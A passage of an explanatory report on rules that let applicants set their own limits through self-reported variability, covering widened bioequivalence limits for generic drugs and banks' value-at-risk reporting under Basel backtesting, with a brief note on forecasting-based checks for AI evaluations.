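CV is the original drug's within-person variation, and s is the corresponding standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The constant 0.760 makes the limits start at 80% and 125% when CV is 30%. They stop widening when CV reaches 50%, at 69.84% and 143.19%.

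The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a larger constant, 0.893, sets no such cap, and also applies the method to total exposure. Its test checks that the squared difference between the products, allowing for uncertainty, is small enough compared with the original's variance. The table shows the limits this implies.

| Original's within-person variation | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
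| 30% | 80–125% | 80–125% |
| 40% | 75–134% | 71–141% |
| 50% | 70–143% | 66–152% |
| 60% | 70–143% | 61–164% |

Both regulators also require the measured ratio itself to lie between 80% and 125%, so the wider limits apply only to the interval around it.

The applicant estimates the original drug's variability from its own trial. For a variation of 30% in a trial with 24 participants, Schütz and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23% to 43%. At 43%, the European limits would be about 73% and 137%. Two companies copying the same drug can therefore face different limits. BEBAC objects that each study "sets its own rules, awarding ones with high variability".

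The same product can pass or fail depending on the method. In *Pimobendan oral solution is bioequivalent to pimobendan chewable tablets in beagle dogs*, Kuhlmann and Markert (2025) tested a new solution of pimobendan, a heart drug for dogs, against the tablets, giving 24 dogs each product twice. The solution produced about 15% less total exposure than the tablets and failed the ordinary 80–125% test. It passed under the US method because the tablets' variability widened the implied limits for total exposure to about 69–145%. It would still have failed under the European rule, which didn't widen those limits.

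Companies also use the method when they don't need it. In *Pharmacokinetic and bioequivalence evaluation of two abiraterone acetate tablets under fasting conditions*, a trial of a cancer drug in healthy Chinese volunteers, the original drug was variable enough for scaling, but the ordinary confidence intervals already lay between 80% and 125%.

### When noise helps the applicant

Under the European rule, extra noise in a trial widens the confidence interval, which hurts the applicant, but also widens the limits, which helps. The table shows which effect is larger in a trial where 24 people take each product twice and both products are equally variable. The last two columns show how far the generic's measured average can exceed the original's before the generic fails.

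| Measured variation | Fixed limits of 80–125% | European widened limits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 13% |
| 40% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 6% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 15% |

Noise always reduces the allowed difference under fixed limits, but under the widened limits it increases the allowed difference until the variation reaches 50%. Beyond that, the cap stops the limits from widening, and more noise reduces the allowed difference again.

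The applicant can't exploit this simply by making an erratic generic, because the limits depend only on the original's variance. If only the generic became more variable, the confidence interval would widen but the limits would not change. To benefit from noise, the applicant would have to make the original look more variable, for example through careless blood sampling or an imprecise laboratory method. These flaws would normally affect the generic too, but the applicant could still benefit on balance, as the table shows.

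None of the studies described here documents a company doing this deliberately. The rule creates the incentive, but a company would be risking an expensive trial without knowing in advance where the estimate would end up. The applicant and the reference are also less separate when one company makes both products, as Boehringer Ingelheim did in the pimobendan study.

### False approvals without any gaming

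Chance alone can cause false approvals. Schütz and colleagues simulated a million trials for each combination of rule, trial size and variability, using generics whose true ratio was exactly at the upper limit. Such a product should pass no more than 5% of the time. False approvals were most common when the original's true variation was 30%, where the limits start to widen.

| Rule | 24 participants | 48 participants |
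|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits of 80–125% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Europe | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Canada (cap at 67–150%) | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| United States | 13.4% | 17.1% |
| Gulf states (75–133% above a variation of 30%) | 14.9% | 23.2% |

At that point, about half the trials overestimate the variation and so use limits that are too wide. A generic at 125% of the original then falls inside the limits. A larger trial is more likely to confirm that it does, so adding participants raises the rate of false approvals. The effect is strongest in the United States and the Gulf states because their limits jump when the variation reaches 30%, while European limits widen gradually.

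The false approval rate falls as the variation moves away from 30%. In BEBAC's simulations of the European rules with 24 participants, it is 5.9% at a variation of 40% and 3.3% at 50%. But these simulations count an approval as false only if the product is at or beyond the widened limit, which is 134% at a variation of 40%. By a rough calculation, a generic at 125% would pass that trial about one time in five, compared with one in twenty under fixed limits.

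The FDA calculates a lower error rate because it treats the limits as wider from a variation of about 25%, although its approval rule doesn't widen them until 30%. With 24 participants, the highest rate of false approvals is then 6.6%. Schütz and colleagues call this "mathematical prestidigitation" because the agency doesn't approve products under the limits used in that calculation.

There is little sign that patients have suffered. Schall and Endrenyi cite a literature search from 2000 that found essentially no evidence that switching between bioequivalent products caused treatment to fail. Schütz and colleagues also see no evident problems, apart from case reports about drugs for which small differences in dose matter. However, much of this experience comes from products approved under the ordinary limits, and doctors would struggle to notice a modest difference in a drug whose levels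 already vary widely.

### Safeguards and corrections

Regulators that use widened limits have several safeguards besides the caps:

- Each participant must take the original at least twice. The company can then measure how much the original varies within one person, separately from differences between people.
- European regulators require the company to show that outliers didn't cause the high variability. The FDA doesn't recommend this check, and Schütz and colleagues note that extreme values are a normal feature of highly variable data. Schütz once suggested box plots for spotting outliers, as a joke, and the suggestion ended up in official European guidance.
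- The measured ratio must lie between 80% and 125%, which stops a company from passing a generic with a very different average just because the data are noisy.

If a completed trial had less than 80% power, Brazil's regulator also tests whether the generic varies more than the original, according to *The bioequivalence study design recommendations for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (Fernandes, van Oudtshoorn and colleagues, 2024). The regulator rejects the study if the difference is significant.

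None of these safeguards removes the extra false approvals, because the limits still depend on an estimate. One correction is to use a stricter significance level. A forum post titled *Molins et al. (2017)* compares two versions of this correction for a drug with a variation of 40% and a target power of 90%. The uncorrected European method needs 42 participants and has a false-approval rate of 5.6%. The version that treats the measured variation as the true one lowers the rate to 5% and needs 44 participants, while a more cautious version needs 78.

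Regulators already accept a similar correction for two-stage trials. Many let a company use the variability measured in the first stage to choose the final number of participants, but the company then typically has to use a 94% confidence interval instead of a 90% one.

The company could also choose its rule before seeing the data. Paixao, Garcia Arieta and colleagues suggest this in *A Two-Way Proposal for the Determination of Bioequivalence* (2024) for drugs where small differences in dose matter. In Europe, the limits for these drugs are normally 90% and 111%. The company would commit in its trial plan either to those limits or to limits that depend on the original drug's variability. In an earlier version of the proposal, the trial data determined which limits applied, and the false-approval rate reached 7%. With the choice fixed in advance and the significance level lowered from 5% to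 4.2%, the rate stayed below 5% in every simulation, and trials needed only slightly more participants. Paixao and colleagues expect the approach to work similarly for highly variable drugs.

Schütz and colleagues would prefer fixed limits that are wider than 80–125%, so that everyone knows in advance how large a difference is acceptable. The results for the Gulf states show that fixing the width isn't enough if the use of the wider limits still depends on each trial's results. Regulators would also have to decide in advance which drugs qualify for the wider limits.

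An international guideline may settle some of these differences. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation, is writing a series of guidelines on generic tablets and capsules. It adopted the second part, *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), in August, but that part deals with additional strengths of a drug. The third part will cover highly variable drugs, and its public draft is due in about June 2027, according to an FDA timetable.

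## Banks that report their own risk

Banks gain from understating their uncertainty, unlike laboratories, which can gain from overstating it. A bank must hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and its supervisor requires more capital if the bank's trading is riskier. The rules of the Basel Committee, an international group of supervisors, allow large banks to measure that risk with their own models if their supervisor approves.

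### Value-at-risk and the multiplier

The usual measure is value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation. Under the rules that Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, the basic formula was

required capital = k × VaR over ten days

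Banks typically calculated the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day VaR by √10. The multiplier k depended on backtesting, which compares each day's result with the VaR the bank had reported. A day when the loss exceeds the reported VaR is called an exception.

| Exceptions in the past 250 trading days | Zone | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
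| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The burden of proof also depended on the zone. In the green zone, supervisors presumed the model was adequate. In the yellow zone, the bank had to show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the supervisor could suspend the model and impose a standard formula that required more capital.

### Less capital now, more later

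Suppose a bank's daily trading results have a standard deviation of $10 million. Its true VaR is $23.3 million for one day and $73.6 million for ten, so with k = 3 it needs $221 million of capital. If it reports a standard deviation of $8 million instead, it needs only $177 million. Its losses will then exceed the reported VaR on about 3.1% of days, roughly eight times a year.

The table assumes that the supervisor updates k once a year (in practice, reviews are quarterly) and that daily results are independent. The second-year figures are averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

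| Bank's report | Capital in year 1 | Average capital in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest in both years | $221 million | $224 million |
| 20% too low in both years | $177 million | $216 million |
| 20% too low in year 1, honest in year 2 | $177 million | $270 million |

A bank that keeps understating its risk needs less capital in both years, even though it has an 89% chance of leaving the green zone. If the supervisor makes it correct the model, it holds $44 million less capital in the first year and about $45 million more in the second. This benefits a bank that finds capital much harder to raise in the first year than in the second.

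Under a proper scoring rule, a bank would get its lowest expected penalty by reporting its risk honestly. The multiplier doesn't create that incentive, partly because it can't exceed 4. A bank that reported half its true risk would almost certainly reach the maximum and still need about a third less capital than an honest bank. Only the supervisor's power to reject the model deters an understatement that large.

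### Banks that were short of capital

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks respond to this incentive. They collected VaR figures and exceptions by hand from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter between 2002 and 2013.

The researchers compared each bank's equity (its own funds as a share of its assets) at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter. Counting exceptions helps separate understatement from risk-taking, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in 100. The researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them in a given quarter.

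When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter. The average was 0.54 per quarter, and accurate models would have produced about 0.63. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. The effect was also stronger at banks with larger trading businesses and after a bank's share price had fallen. In a rough calculation, Begley and colleagues estimated that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its risk by about 20%.

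A second test used the jump in penalties between the green and yellow zones. A bank with at most three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if it reports honestly, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight will probably be in the yellow zone anyway and loses less from another exception. The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and the second averaged 2.38.

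Incentives alone can't explain a gap that large, because a bad model causes exceptions both before and after the threshold. Begley and colleagues argue that model quality wouldn't change abruptly at the threshold, and they found no meaningful effect when they moved it elsewhere. Low equity was also associated with more additional exceptions in the yellow group than in the green group, but the yellow group has only 24 observations.

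The main weakness is that the evidence comes mostly from one crisis. When the researchers excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and adjusted for differences between banks and quarters, the effect of equity was indistinguishable from zero. Banks may understate their risk when capital is scarce, as they have an incentive to do, or the banks that lost the most capital may also have had the models least prepared for a crisis. The result held when Begley and colleagues dropped 2007, the year models had had the least time to adjust, and also when they accounted for each bank's recent exceptions. Bad models are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a sample of 16 banks is too small to settle the question.

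### Why the penalties deter weakly

*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) examined 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and found 252 changes to their risk models, of which 146 lowered required capital. Where banks disclosed the amounts, loosening a model reduced required capital by more than $125 million on average, and tightening one increased it by just over $50 million. The extra capital banks had to hold because of exceptions averaged only about $11 million per quarter.

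The $11 million average understates the penalty for a bank that gets caught, because it includes the roughly 90% of quarters in which no penalty applied. When a penalty did apply, it must have averaged roughly $110 million, close to the saving from a looser model. The low average still matters to a bank deciding whether to loosen its model, since the bank will probably face no penalty until markets become turbulent. The penalty is also extra capital rather than a fine, so the bank keeps the money and bears only the cost of raising and holding it.

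Penalties also did little to make banks improve their models. Sizova estimates that each additional exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model, and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one. When banks revised their models after a penalty, they had more exceptions on average. Under-reporting was lower where supervisors had more training, which suggests that close inspection may achieve more than the multiplier.

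### Lower figures from permitted methods

A bank can lower its value at risk (VaR) without entering a false number, by using choices that the rules leave open. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, studies three of these choices using data on 17 banks from 2002 to 2019.

| More conservative choice | Alternative | Difference in reported VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate many random market scenarios | Rely on past market movements | 10% higher |
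| Scale up the one-day VaR | Calculate the ten-day VaR directly | 13% higher |
| Use more than one year of data | Use the minimum of one year | 50% higher |

None of these choices had an economically significant effect on a bank's chance of a penalty. Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. The pattern therefore looks strategic, although a supervisor could hardly call any single choice dishonest.

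The 50% figure is the least certain. Only one bank changed how much data it used, so the estimate mostly compares different banks, which may differ in other ways. More data also doesn't guarantee a safer model. Banks that used more than the minimum had about 38% more exceptions, mainly because their calculations still included the calm years before the crisis after it began.

Supervisors seem to limit this freedom when a change needs their approval. Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks with low equity were less likely than others to move to an approved tighter model, but no more likely to get a looser one approved. The researchers couldn't see which requests supervisors had refused, so they can only infer that some banks asked for looser models and didn't get them.

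### Banks that overstated their risk

Earlier research found the opposite problem. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Losses exceeded the banks' 99% VaR on two of 7,354 trading days, but accurate figures would have produced about 74 such days. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%.

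Banks outside Canada did this too. *Banks, Internal Models, and the Problem of Adverse Selection* (Ewerhart, 2002) cites a Basel Committee survey of more than 40 banks in the second half of 1998. Almost half had no exceptions in those six months. If the banks had reported honestly, about 28% would have had none.

Fear of the multiplier can't explain so much caution. If the bank in the example overstated its VaR by 49%, it would have about as few exceptions as the Canadian banks. It would need $108 million more capital to avoid an average penalty of less than $4 million. Ewerhart likewise notes that calculations based on the Basel penalties predict understatement.

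Pérignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to how banks combined their figures. A bank that adds the VaR of its currency trading to that of its share trading overstates its total risk, because the two rarely have their worst day together. Ewerhart argues that prudent banks invest and report too conservatively because a supervisor can't tell them from reckless ones and must limit the risk of both. Banks may also want to avoid the scrutiny that comes with the yellow zone, which an honest bank has about an 11% chance of entering in any year through bad luck.

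These findings are compatible with those of Begley and colleagues, whose sample shows both patterns. The banks in that sample averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. A model based on past market data tends to overstate risk if markets have since become calmer and understate it if they have become more volatile.

The studies also measure different things. Pérignon and colleagues compared reported VaR with actual losses, while Begley and colleagues compared the same bank's reports when it had more or less equity. A bank might overstate its risk by 40% when it has plenty of equity and by 10% when it has little. It would look cautious in the first study, but its reports would still depend on how much equity it had.

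### What 250 outcomes can show

A trading bank makes a new forecast every day and learns the result a day later. In the example, the supervisor learns almost nothing from one day, because the chance of an exception is 1% for the honest bank and 3.1% for the one that understates its risk by 20%. Over 250 days, the supervisor has an 89% chance of seeing enough exceptions to put the second bank in the yellow or red zone. Smaller understatements are harder to catch, and a bank whose VaR is 10% too low would stay in the green zone about half the time.

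A one-off AI evaluation has no such record. Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 produced a single uplift estimate of 1.97, and nobody will observe the true uplift to check an interval against it. An evaluator could get closer to backtesting by having the developer forecast the results of many small tests before the evaluator runs them.

Having many outcomes to test against helps only if they measure what the model forecasts. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, by Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees, commissions and intraday trading revenue. Suppose the bank in the example also earns a steady $3 million a day in fees. If it understates its VaR by 20%, counting the fees lowers its average from about eight exceptions a year to about four, so it will often stay in the green zone.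 The supervisor therefore needs to specify how the bank calculates the outcomes as well as the forecasts.

Counting exceptions also can't distinguish a dishonest bank from an unlucky one when markets suddenly become volatile. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank with the average number of exceptions at other banks in the same quarter. They also suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was at the time, since a fixed penalty is weakest when a bank most needs to save capital.

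### Which rules apply in 2026

The Basel Committee has since replaced these rules with the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Mariathasan and colleagues note, however, that supervisors still use VaR for backtesting. Sizova warns that the new rules halve the maximum addition to the multiplier. They also halve the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so exceptions can still raise required capital by up to a third.

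Countries are adopting the framework at different speeds. According to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026), the European Commission announced a three-year delay in June to see how the United States and Britain would implement the same standards. US regulators had proposed their version without a deadline, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

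Some banks already under the new FRTB rules have given up using their own models to set market risk capital. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formula. Under that approach, a bank can't lower its requirement by adjusting its VaR model, but the formula may fit its actual risks less well. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of internal models, even with reforms modelled on the softer US proposal.
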